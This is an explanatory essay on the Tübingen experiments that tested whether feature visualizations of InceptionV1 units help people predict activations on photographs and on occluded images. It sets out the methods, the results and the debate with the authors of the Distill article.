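# The Tübingen experiments on whether feature visualizations help people predict neuron activations

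## What feature visualizations are and what was claimed for them

Feature visualization is a technique from interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. For a network that processes images, a program computes a picture that activates one chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, and a researcher looks at the picture to learn what that part responds to. Between 2020 and 2023, a group around Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel in Tübingen, Germany, tested whether seeing such pictures helps people predict how the network will respond to a photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020; ICLR 2021) found that the pictures helped, though ordinary photographs that activate the same part of the network helped more. *How Well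 do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) then tested whether the pictures help people predict the effect of covering part of an image.

### Units and activations

Both studies concern convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer has many small filters, and each filter slides over the previous layer's output and computes one number at every position. The numbers from one filter form a grid, called a channel. Zimmermann and colleagues average this grid into a single number, the channel's activation for that image, and call a channel treated this way a "unit". Borowski and colleagues call the same thing a "feature map". Other authors often say "neuron", which can mean either the channel or one position in it.

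Both studies used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. The Tübingen group chose it because the researchers whose visualization method they were testing had worked with it. In the first study, the group measured activations before the step that sets negative values to zero, so each unit had a low extreme as well as a high one, and it was possible to look for images that produce either.

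### How the images are made

The idea of looking for the image that activates a cell most comes from neuroscience. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. The easy way to repeat this with an artificial network is to run a large collection of photographs through it and keep the ones that activate a given unit most. But photographs are ambiguous. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that picture alone whether it responded to the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack the most informative images.

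The alternative is to compute an image from scratch, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009 as "activation maximization". Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an image x, and let x begin as random noise. Since the network is differentiable, a program can work out for every pixel how the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

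x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t)

Here t is the step number and ε is the step size. The procedure uses much the same arithmetic as training a network, but it changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed.

The procedure usually produces noise when run in this bare form. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but that no person would recognize as anything. Both Tübingen studies used the method from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill. Olah and colleagues attribute part of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say they do not fully understand the noise, but they connect it with adversarial examples, which are images that differ only slightly from, say, a photograph of a school bus but that a network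 labels "ostrich".

So researchers constrain the search. The general form is to maximize a(x) − R(x), where R penalizes images that look unnatural in some specified way. One option is to reduce high frequencies, either by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at each step. This suppresses the noise but also discourages genuine sharp edges. Researchers can also require the image to keep activating the unit after small shifts, rotations or changes of scale, which fragile noise patterns fail to do.

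The Distill recipe runs for 2,560 steps. At every step the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding away. It represents the image as a sum of waves with the colours decorrelated, and optimizes the waves instead of the pixels. This replaces an explicit frequency penalty and also reduces fine-grained noise. The three authors were not sure whether it constrains the result or only reaches the same images faster.

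To produce several different images for one unit, the program maximizes a diversity term along with the activation. For each image, it computes a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly every pair of channels in the layer responds together. The Gram matrix comes from work on artistic style transfer, where it describes an image's style. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between two images' Gram matrices, summed over all pairs of images. The resulting images all activate the unit strongly but differ in style. Borowski and colleagues used the published settings and added the diversity term whenever participants were to see more than one synthetic image.

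### Why the constraints cause worry

Every constraint is a person's decision about what the picture may look like. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017) calls this a "pre-interpretation", because somebody has steered the image towards natural-looking structure before anybody reads meaning into it. The Distill article recognises the same problem and describes a spectrum of constraints. Using no constraints produces adversarial noise, and the most constrained option is to pick photographs from a dataset. Methods that use a second network trained to produce realistic images are close to the constrained end. They give the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the second one. The Distill method is well towards the lightly constrained end, which is a point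 in its favour.

Borowski and colleagues still give the worry some support with a measurement in their appendix. Their synthetic images almost always activated the units about ten times as strongly as the most strongly activating photographs did. When they stopped the optimization early, at the level the photographs reach, the images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The readable structure therefore appears at activations far above those the photographs produce. Exaggerated images can still be accurate, but how well these describe a unit's response to real photographs needs checking.

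### The case for optimizing

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert themselves asked why one shouldn't just look through the dataset instead. Their main answer was that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". The standard illustration is dogs' eyes. In photographs they nearly always appear with the rest of the dog's face, so a unit that responds only to eyes and a unit that responds to whole faces may well pick out the same photographs. Optimization can produce eyes without a face, and it doesn't favor adding a face if only the eyes affect the activation. The article also mentions flexibility as an advantage, since one can ask, for instance, how an image would have to change for a second unit to become active as well.

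Later work from the same circle made the causal claim more firmly. In *Zoom In*, the first essay in a series on how units connect inside networks like InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) discuss units that seem to detect curves. Optimizing an image for such a unit reliably produces curves. They argue that this "establishes a causal link", because the optimizer added everything in the image to raise the activation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) make the same argument about "running it in reverse".

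This is a strong argument about the network, because an optimized image contains only what the gradient and the constraints put there, while a photograph contains whatever happened to be in front of the camera. But it leaves open whether a person can identify the cause by looking at the image. The Distill article includes an example of how that can go wrong. For one unit in a middle layer, a single optimized image shows eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer would guess that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. A set of diverse images for the same unit includes some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggests that the unit responds to fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

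### What the authors conceded

The article lists other limits besides the fur example. Optimization generally produces one extremely positive example, or with some effort a very negative one too, whereas a dataset shows researchers images across the whole range of activations. The diversity term helps, but it can introduce unrelated features, such as stray eyes, and make images differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, it doesn't clearly separate soccer balls from tennis balls, as one would like. Some units respond to mixtures with no common theme, such as one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The article treats these cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to study. It says that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

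Olah and colleagues also used other evidence besides synthetic images. Feature visualization is one of seven arguments they give for curve detectors, and they treat photographs as a natural complement to it, because photographs can show whether a second kind of image also activates the unit. The testable claim was that synthetic images give precise information about what causes a unit to activate, and that photographs lack this information. Nobody in this debate claimed that synthetic images make photographs unnecessary.

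### The doubts that led to a test

Articles on feature visualization tend to show the units that came out well, and Borowski and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who asked in 2015 how representative such pictures are. Adversarial examples raise a deeper doubt, because they show that changes invisible to people can flip a network's answer. If a unit depends partly on patterns of that kind, a method tuned to produce readable pictures could leave them out and give viewers a clear but incomplete account of the unit. An image that maximizes a unit's activation may also reveal nothing about a different feature that brings the unit to 70% of its maximum. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that, mathematically, knowing where a function peaks is generally not enough to describe the function.

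Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition, which risked illusory progress and in some cases had already caused it. Olah and colleagues were confident that most units are understandable because they had spent thousands of hours studying them. That is serious evidence, and their essay includes several independent checks on particular units. But an outsider can't easily tell how much of their understanding came from the synthetic images.

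### Turning the claim into a measurement

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already proposed experiments to replace the "you'll know it when you see it" standard for interpretability. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and a new input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person says how the input would need to change for the output to change. They also suggest asking people which of two explanations is better, but describe this as a basic test of face validity, and an explanation could pass it by looking convincing. The first Tübingen study uses forward simulation, and the second borrows from counterfactual simulation.

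Participants couldn't name a unit's exact numerical output by looking at a picture, so the Tübingen group used a format from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception by having people make many small, controlled decisions. The participant sees reference images, synthetic or photographic, which serve as the explanation of one unit. Next to them are two query images, and the participant has to choose the one that activates the unit more strongly. This is called a two-alternative forced choice. "Don't know" is not an option, so cautious participants can't lower their scores by declining to answer, and guessing yields 50% correct on average.

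The reference and query images have to be different, or the task becomes a memory test. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) cites three earlier simulation studies that used the same items to explain the model and to test the participants. The Tübingen experiments used different images for reference and query, except in a few deliberately obvious trials in the first study that checked whether participants were paying attention.

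Since half the answers would be right by luck, raw percentages flatter the participants. A simple correction assumes that a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and flips a coin in the rest. The share correct is then p = k + (1 − k)/2, and solving for k gives

k = 2p − 1

A score of 50% thus corresponds to k = 0, and a score of 75% to k = 50%. *Categorizing and comparing psychophysical detection strategies based on biomechanical responses*, a study of how people sense small disturbances to their posture, uses the same model and gives it as the reason researchers traditionally set the threshold for detecting a stimulus at 75% or higher.

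The assumption that people either know or guess is too strict. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, five people had to say which of three intervals contained a faint touch and name a second choice. When the first choice was wrong, the second was right about 67% of the time, where blind guessing would have given 50%. So they had some information even on the trials they got wrong. The same probably holds for pictures, where a participant may lean towards one image without being sure. For this reason, k is best read as a rescaling of p that puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100%, rather than as the share of trials in which somebody knew the answer. Both Tübingen studies report the uncorrected p.

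In both studies, the "±" after an average accuracy means two standard errors. A standard error estimates how much the average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new samples, and two standard errors on either side of the average give a roughly 95% confidence interval. For example, a result of 70 ± 4% has a standard error of 2 points and a plausible range of about 66% to 74%.

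## Choosing which of two photographs activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues ran two experiments in their laboratory, one with 10 participants and one with 23. In both, every participant did the same basic task many times.

### One trial

The participant sees twenty images, all chosen for one unit. The nine references on the right activate the unit strongly, and the nine on the left activate it very weakly. The two query photographs are in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Each query has its own buttons for "not confident", "somewhat confident" and "very confident", so one click records both the choice and the confidence. There is no time limit, but the program records how long the answer took. A green frame then appears around the correct photograph so that participants can learn from each trial. Lay participants in particular said afterwards that this had helped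 them.

The task needs no technical vocabulary. For lay participants, the first author described the images on the right as a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which of the two middle images would be another favorite.

The references are either all synthetic or all photographs, but the queries are always photographs, because in practice people want to understand how networks respond to natural images. The group ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through InceptionV1, ranked them by activation for each unit, and kept only the most and least activating ones. They split these into batches so that different participants saw different photographs and no result depended on a single image. With nine references on each side, the weakly activating query came from the bottom 20 images. Because of a small coding error, the strongly activating query came from ranks 91 to 110, which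 are still within the top 0.25%.

The group kept negative activations, so the images called "weakly activating" drive the unit's activation well below zero and can look like the opposite of the strongly activating ones. For one unit in an early layer, the two sets seem to differ in whether stripes run horizontally or vertically.

### The two experiments

The ten participants in Experiment I all knew convolutional networks, and most had some experience with feature visualization. The experiment used 45 units from InceptionV1, which has nine modules, each with four branches that process the image in parallel with different filter sizes. The researchers drew one unit at random from every branch of every module, 36 in all, and added one unit per module that looked especially easy to interpret. Each participant judged every unit three times, with synthetic references, with natural references and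 with no references, and saw new query photographs each time. The trials without references tested whether people could guess the answer from the two query photographs alone.

Experiment II had 10 experts and 13 lay participants and covered 80 units from five of the nine modules. It mainly compared four ways of presenting the references: one strongly activating image, one strong and one weak, nine strong, or nine strong and nine weak. Each participant did 160 trials, 20 for every combination of presentation and image type.

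Participants paid attention. In the deliberately obvious trials, where one query was a copy of a reference, they missed only 2 of 180 in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II.

### Photographs helped more

In Experiment I, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic reference images and in 92 ± 2% with photographs as references. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The synthetic images therefore helped a lot, but the photographs helped more. This surprised the group, which had included the photographs only as a baseline.

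The ten-point gap means that the share of wrong answers fell by more than half, from 18% with synthetic references to 8% with photographs. Over 45 trials, that is about eight mistakes compared with fewer than four. On the scale that corrects for guessing, k rises from 64% to 84%. When they answered correctly, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and much more often said they were very confident. This makes it unlikely that they did better with photographs simply by taking more care.

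Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in most layers and in all four kinds of branch, but not for every unit. For one unit, nine of ten participants answered correctly with photographs and four of ten with synthetic references. For another, these numbers were reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few to draw conclusions about any single unit. The group noticed that the hard cases tended to have very varied references or features that matched no familiar concept, while the easy ones showed clear shapes or parts of objects. They also said they were often surprised when participants got a trial right, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

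Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a slider from −100 to +100, how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of photographs that activate the same unit. The average rating was roughly neutral and individual ratings varied widely, even though all three units were among the easily interpretable ones. In Experiment II, participants rated the images again at the end, and the ratings had improved significantly for only one of the three units. A few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to interpret.

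### One reference or eighteen

Articles on feature visualization often show a single image per unit, so the condition with one strongly activating reference is closest to what their readers see. In this condition, participants scored 65 ± 5% with a synthetic image and 73 ± 4% with a photograph, according to the abstract (the body of the paper gives 64% for the synthetic image). In terms of k, these scores are 30% and 46%. A single synthetic image thus gave people only a weak idea of what a unit responds to.

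Extra references improved accuracy, and photographs improved it much more than synthetic images did. With nine strong and nine weak references, participants in Experiment II scored 72 ± 4% when the references were synthetic images and 91 ± 3% when they were photographs. These scores were about 7 and 18 points higher than with a single reference of the same kind, so one photograph was about as useful as eighteen synthetic images.

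This last condition repeats Experiment I, and the score for photographs hardly changed, but the score for synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. Participants in Experiment II had fewer trials per condition in which to learn from feedback, and most of the units were different, either of which might explain some of the drop. The nine easily interpretable units in Experiment I can't explain all of it, because even if everyone had answered those perfectly, the score on the remaining 36 would still have been about 78%. With samples this small, some of the difference may be chance. Whatever the cause, 82% looks like a high estimate for synthetic images.

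### Expertise and hand-picked units

Experts did not do significantly better than lay participants. If expertise had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur 44% of the time (p = 0.44). The advantage of photographs was also similar in both groups. The researchers had not expected these results, which suggested that later studies could recruit lay participants online.

The comparison of experts with lay people is weaker evidence about the kind of expertise that Olah and colleagues have. The experts were people familiar with convolutional networks, and only some of them had used feature visualization. Borowski and colleagues split the experts by experience but found no consistent pattern. With synthetic images, scores fell with experience in Experiment I and rose with it in Experiment II, and some subgroups contained only one person. Nobody in the study had spent thousands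 of hours looking at the units of InceptionV1. With 10 experts and 13 lay people, the comparison could also easily miss a moderate difference.

The hand-picked units were included to test Kriegeskorte's worry that published visualizations are unrepresentative. Participants did slightly better on them than on the random units, but the difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = 0.18) or for photographs (p = 0.59). It was significant when the group pooled both kinds of reference (p = 0.035), so there is probably a small effect. All nine hand-picked units came from the same kind of branch, and the group had to choose two of them itself because the Distill authors' overview had no suitable unit for those modules. The results are therefore only weak evidence that selection hardly matters, though they do count against the idea that published examples are very unrepresentative.

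### The online replication

The first study had only ten participants, so the group repeated it before its second study. For this replication, described in their appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned 130 to synthetic references and 130 to natural ones. They chose this number to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Each person answered nine main trials, one for each module, and the units all came from the branch with 3 × 3 filters. The researchers excluded people who failed the obvious trials, always clicked on the same side or rushed through the instructions.

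Participants chose correctly in 65 ± 3% of trials with synthetic references and 84 ± 3% with photographs. Both scores are lower than in Experiment I, as one might expect given two practice trials and no experimenter in the room, but the gap between them is nearly twice as large. Each participant saw only one kind of reference, so nobody could carry over a strategy from one kind to the other.

| Experiment | References | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, natural | k, synthetic | k, natural |
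|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | 64% | 84% |
| Experiment II | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | 44% | 82% |
| Experiment II | 1 strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | 30% | 46% |
| Online replication | as in Experiment I | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% | 30% | 68% |

The order of the two methods is the same in every row. It is harder to say what the scores measure.

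### Answering by elimination

Some participants in Experiment I said the weakly activating references had been a crucial clue. If one query clearly belonged with those references, participants could choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to. This was one reason the group varied the references in Experiment II.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can do by elimination. They used photographs as references and replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000), which reveal little or nothing about the unit. Anyone who relied on knowing what activates the unit should then have dropped to 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for units from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for units from ViT-B/32, a transformer. These scores correspond to k values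 of 20% and about 7%.

Neither figure can be subtracted from the Tübingen scores, because the bonus evidently depends on the network and nobody measured it for InceptionV1. But some of the 82% and the 92% probably comes from elimination. Elimination can't fully explain the gap between them, because participants also did better with photographs in the two conditions of Experiment II that had no weakly activating references.

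### Two extreme photographs

The task is also easy by design. Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how well people could do under the best conditions, so they took the two queries from opposite extremes and left out the more than 99% of photographs in between. They say synthetic images might help less if the queries were closer together, and they planned to test this next. The scores are therefore best read as approximate upper bounds, since better optimization settings might have produced more helpful images. The gap between the two methods could be larger or smaller on a harder task. Participants with photographs scored 92%, which left them little room to improve and may have narrowed the gap.

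In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved that knowing which images maximize and minimize a function does not, in general, guarantee that a viewer can tell even whether a new image falls nearer the maximum or the minimum. For nearly any function where a viewer's way of predicting from those images works, there is another with the same two extremes where it fails. This is compatible with the 82% result. People evidently read many of InceptionV1's units correctly, at least at the extremes, but that result applies to those units and those people, and researchers have to check it again for other networks.

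### The difference in activation strength

The synthetic references activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so the photographs may have helped participants more only because they activated the units at strengths closer to those of the queries. Stopping the optimization early removes this difference, but the resulting images are barely recognizable, and participants would almost certainly have done worse with them. The mismatch therefore gives little reason to think that the study was unfair to feature visualization, although this method can't separate the effect of activation strength from the effect of using synthetic images.

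### Matching photographs with photographs

The most serious objection is that natural references resemble natural queries. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues explain that participants are only judging which of the two central images is more similar to the reference images on the right. When the references are photographs too, participants can use any similarity, including a similar background or the same kind of animal. With synthetic references, they first have to work out what an odd-looking pattern would correspond to in a photograph.

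Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is mainly meant to show how a unit behaves on natural inputs, so photographs are the right test. They add that defenders of feature visualization had presented its independence from natural images as an advantage, since this was supposed to show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If that precision doesn't help people predict a unit's responses to photographs, it is of limited use for understanding how the unit handles them.

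Geirhos and colleagues suggest that synthetic images differ from photographs in more than appearance. They looked at units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class such as cats, and compared the activations that different images produce throughout the network. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic image of a class resembled those for photographs of that class about as little as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. If synthetic images and photographs of the same class share so few features inside the network, a person comparing them may also find little in common. Geirhos and colleagues call this a "candidate explanation", and it is tentative because they checked ten classes in the last layer, whereas the participants in Tübingen had judged units in the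 middle of the network.

The group's reply is convincing on the practical question. Somebody who wants to predict which photographs will activate a unit should look at several photographs. The reply is less convincing as an answer to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's claim about causes. Take the earlier example of a unit that responds only to dogs' eyes. Its natural references will show whole dogs, and so will the strongly activating query. A participant who concludes that the unit responds to dogs will choose correctly every time, and so will one who understands that it responds to eyes. The correlations that make photographs ambiguous appear in both the references and the queries, so relying on them doesn't lower a participant's score. To tell the two participants apart, an experimenter would have to change the photograph itself, for instance by covering the eyes. Zimmermann and colleagues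 did something close to this in the second study, and they credit the idea of testing causal understanding to comments from reviewers and audiences on the first.

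## Predicting the effect of covering part of an image, and the response from Distill's authors

On the second study's project page, Zimmermann and colleagues thank "reviewers and commenters (e.g. Chris Olah)" on the earlier paper for stimulating the new work. Olah was the first author of the Distill article whose method the Tübingen group had tested. Zimmermann and colleagues do not say what he wrote, or whether he thought the new experiment was a fair test. Borowski and colleagues also thank Olah for clarifications over Slack, and Ludwig Schubert, another author of the Distill article, gave the group technical information for the second study.

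The new experiment tested the claim that optimized images show what causes a unit to activate, while photographs also show things that merely accompany the cause. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the activation changes when part of the image is covered. To run the test on a large scale, they simplified Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation by having participants choose between two ready-made changes.

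### One photograph covered in two places

The participant sees nine reference images on the left that all activate one unit strongly. A photograph on the right also activates the unit strongly, and two copies of it appear below, each with a square patch covered. The participant has to say which copy activates the unit more. The instructions refer to images that a machine "favors" rather than to activations. Unlike the first study, this one has no weakly activating references, so participants can't answer by elimination, as some probably did before.

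The square measures 90 × 90 pixels. That is 40% of the image's side length and therefore 16% of its area. Its colour is the average of the pixels underneath. To decide where to put it, a program tried every possible position and measured the unit's activation each time. If x(p) is the photograph with the square at position p, the two copies use the positions

p_low = argmin a(x(p)) and p_high = argmax a(x(p))

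The first position lowers the activation as far as one square can, and the second leaves it as high as possible. The squares can overlap. The correct answer is always the copy with the square at p_high. For a unit that responds to dogs' heads, the first square would probably cover the head and the second a piece of lawn.

A flat square in a photograph is unusual input for a network, and the unit might react to the square itself. The group therefore compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering, and found an overlap for 97.8% of the images. Overlap is a lenient standard, but the squares evidently didn't completely disrupt the network's classifications. The researchers also checked that the reference photographs seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query, because otherwise the task might have measured how well people recognize a category.

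### Five groups of participants

The 18 units all came from Experiment I of the first study, one from the 3 × 3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each module. The group recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 250 people, 50 for each of five conditions:

- Synthetic: nine optimized images made with the Distill method and its diversity term.
- Natural: nine photographs from the ImageNet training set that activate the unit very strongly.
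- Mixed: five of these photographs and four synthetic images.
- Blurred: the same photographs as in the natural condition, but blurred everywhere except for one square that contains what matters most to the unit.
- None: no reference images.

Each unit had ten sets of photographs, and five people per condition saw each set. Everyone did 18 main trials, one per unit, and three deliberately obvious ones. Before these, participants with references had to get all four trials in a practice block right. Unlike in the first study, participants received no feedback in the main trials. Roland Zimmermann and Judy Borowski, the two first authors, also did all the trials in all five conditions, to show roughly how well people could do if they fully understood the task and were definitely trying.

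### A small benefit from every kind of reference

Participants who saw synthetic references chose correctly in 68 ± 4% of trials, according to the published abstract (the body of the paper gives 67%). The three groups that saw other references did about equally well. Participants without references still scored 60 ± 3%, and they were the only group to differ significantly from all the others.

| References or rule | Accuracy | k |
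|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68 ± 4% | 36% |
| Natural, mixed or blurred | 66% to 67% | 32% to 34% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 20% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63 ± 1% | 26% |
| Rule: cover the more uniform patch | 63% | 26% |

The synthetic images thus added about 8 points to the score people achieved from the query alone, a fifth of the 40 points between that score and a perfect one. In the online replication of the first study, people scored 65% with synthetic references. Assuming that unaided participants would have guessed and scored about 50%, that is 30% of the way to a perfect score. The benefit of photographs fell much more, from 68% of the way in the replication to about a sixth in the occlusion test.

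The evidence suggests that inattention doesn't explain the similar scores in four groups. Participants took about 4 to 9 seconds per trial, and longer when they had references to look at. The two first authors scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Even this margin may overstate their advantage, since they worked through the same photographs repeatedly, beginning with the trials without references.

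### Rules that use no references

People can score 60% without references because the query photograph contains clues. A photograph that strongly activates a unit often shows an object, and covering the object tends to lower the activation more than covering the background. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple rules based on such clues. For the first, three of them marked the copy in which the square hid less of the most prominent object, and flipped a simulated coin when there was no clear object. This rule was right in 63% of trials on average. The second rule was to pick the copy whose square covers the patch with less variation in its pixels, which a computer can do without recognizing objects. It was equally accurate.

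In the appendix, the group also scores the object rule by majority vote among the three people who marked the objects. The rule then reaches 70 ± 2%, slightly more than participants scored with synthetic references. A majority of three is usually more reliable than one person, so 63% is fairer to compare with the participants' average. But the majority score includes 58 coin flips in 180 trials, which implies that the rule was right about 80% of the time when the photograph had a clear main object. Someone could do well in those trials without knowing anything about the unit.

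Participants seem to have used clues of this kind even when they had references. The group measured how often two people made the same choice with Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of trials in which they agreed and p_e the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The values went up to 0.40. For two people who both choose left and right equally often, that corresponds to agreeing in 70% of trials. Among the simple rules, participants agreed most with one that uses a model of where people look and keeps the more eye-catching patch visible. People with synthetic references were relatively inconsistent with each other. The researchers suspect that photographs are more familiar and so lead different viewers to use the same information.

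### Easy and hard units

Scores varied widely between units. Participants scored close to 50% or a little above on most units, and much higher on a few. One of the easiest, in the pooling branch of the eighth module, seems to respond to yellow and black together, which is easy to spot in very different photographs. Participants scored clearly below 50% on a unit in the second module. They probably shared a wrong idea of what mattered there, since random guessing would have been right about half the time. Neither the references nor the queries for this unit show a clear common feature. For most units, the type of reference made little difference to the score.

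Some trials were also harder because the two copies activated the unit almost equally. The group calculated the relative difference

d = [a(x(p_high)) − a(x(p_low))] / a(x)

where x is the uncovered photograph. Although every query was among the unit's most activating photographs, d varied widely, and participants tended to do better when it was larger. The trend was stronger in the pooling branch than in the 3 × 3 branch. This matters for what a wrong answer means. Suppose a unit responds to fur and fur fills the photograph. Covering any one patch then removes only part of what the unit responds to, and a person who understands the unit perfectly may still pick the wrong copy. Nobody knows what score a person with a correct idea of each unit would reach, though it is probably well below 100%.

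### What equal scores can show

In their abstract, Zimmermann and colleagues write that they "find no evidence" that synthetic images give people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives. At the end of the paper, they make the stronger claim that synthetic images give no causal understanding beyond what the alternatives give. The data support the abstract's claim better, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the uncertainty here is large compared with the effects.

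With scores of 68 ± 4% for synthetic images and 66 ± 3% for an alternative, the standard errors are 2 and 1.5 points. If the two groups are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points, so the observed advantage of 2 points has a plausible range from about −3 to +7. By the same calculation, the advantage of synthetic images over no references is 8 points, with a range from 3 to 13. The data would therefore fit a small disadvantage relative to photographs, but also a true advantage of 5 points, which is more than half of the 8 points that synthetic images added over no references.

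The low score is better evidence against the Distill claim than the comparison with photographs is. If synthetic images gave viewers precise information about causes, we would expect viewers to predict the effect of covering a sixth of the picture more than 68% of the time, even if some trials were impossible to get right. The practice trials show that participants could do the task when the unit was easy, but nine synthetic images gave them little usable information about a typical unit.

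The blurred condition complicates this reading. Its reference photographs nearly gave participants the answer, because only the part that most affected the unit's activation was sharp. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected that this might improve performance, but it didn't. Perhaps blurring removed context that participants needed, or perhaps they knew what to look for but couldn't judge which copy of the image still showed more of it. If the second possibility is right, the task can't distinguish well between good and mediocre explanations, and similar scores for synthetic images and photographs would mean less.

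The size of the squares is also a problem. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limits how precisely a square can cover the part of the image that drives the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues use the example of dogs' eyes to explain the supposed advantage of optimization. If the dog is some distance away, a square covering 16% of the picture will hide the whole head. One participant may believe that the unit responds to eyes and another that it responds to faces, but both will choose the copy with the head visible. Only in a close-up might one square cover the eyes while the other covers a different part of the face. Since the program put the second square wherever it reduced the unit's activation least, that square would often have ended up on the background. Many trials therefore tested whether people could find the important region, which is easier than telling the feature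 that drives the unit from the things around it.

Photographs had beaten synthetic images by 19 points in the online replication of the first study, but that lead disappeared in the occlusion test. Photographs may have helped earlier mainly because they resembled the correct query, which is no use when both options are copies of the same picture. That would support part of the objection to the first study. References of any kind may also have helped too little in the new task for a gap to appear.

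### Using visualizations together with photographs

Distill's authors also answer that they never meant people to look at the synthetic images alone. They held this view before the first Tübingen study came out. Olah and colleagues called the combination of visualizations and photographs "already quite a strong argument" in *Zoom In*, which appeared in March 2020, seven months before the study's preprint.

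In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of tutorial slides, Olah (2020) uses an optimized image to help choose between explanations that photographs leave open. The photographs that most strongly activate one unit suggest that it detects dogs' heads, but Olah points out that, from the photographs alone, it could instead be detecting snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimized image combines snout, eyes and fur in an overall arrangement, and he concludes that the unit detects "something more like a dog head".

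In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the same researchers also used feature visualizations for a more modest purpose, comparing them to variable names in a computer program. A visualization replaces a number such as "unit 379" with something easier to remember, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that it captures everything the unit does. They based their descriptions of units on visualizations, photographs, the connections to neighbouring layers and other analysis. They wrote whole articles about some units and spent only a few minutes on many others.

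*Curve Detectors* is an example of these longer investigations. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the curve units show clocks, so a viewer could easily take it for a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph was responsible, Cammarata and his co-authors traced the unit's activation back to units in the previous layer and visualized those. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a suitable curve. The team then measured the unit's response to artificial curves with different directions and radii. They write that there is "no substitute" for looking at a unit's responses to photographs, because an optimized image may mislead viewers about moderate activations.

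They also describe reading feature visualizations as "a bit of a skill", which could explain why the visualizations helped online participants only a little. The Tübingen data can't confirm or rule this out, because although Zimmermann and Borowski had more practice than the online participants and were only slightly more accurate, neither had the experience that the Distill team had in mind.

The dog's head example shows how a synthetic image could add something to photographs, even if photographs are more useful on their own. That is a reasonable answer to why researchers who need photographs to check a visualization don't use photographs alone. The Distill article contains similar cases, but the method's developers selected all of these examples, so they don't establish how often adding a synthetic image improves a viewer's interpretation.

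The mixed condition was an attempt to measure this. Zimmermann and colleagues included it because looking at both kinds of image together is common in practice, and they thought it might combine the precision of synthetic images with the familiarity of photographs. Participants who saw both did no better than those who saw only one kind, which is evidence against the idea that people learn noticeably more from a quick look at both.

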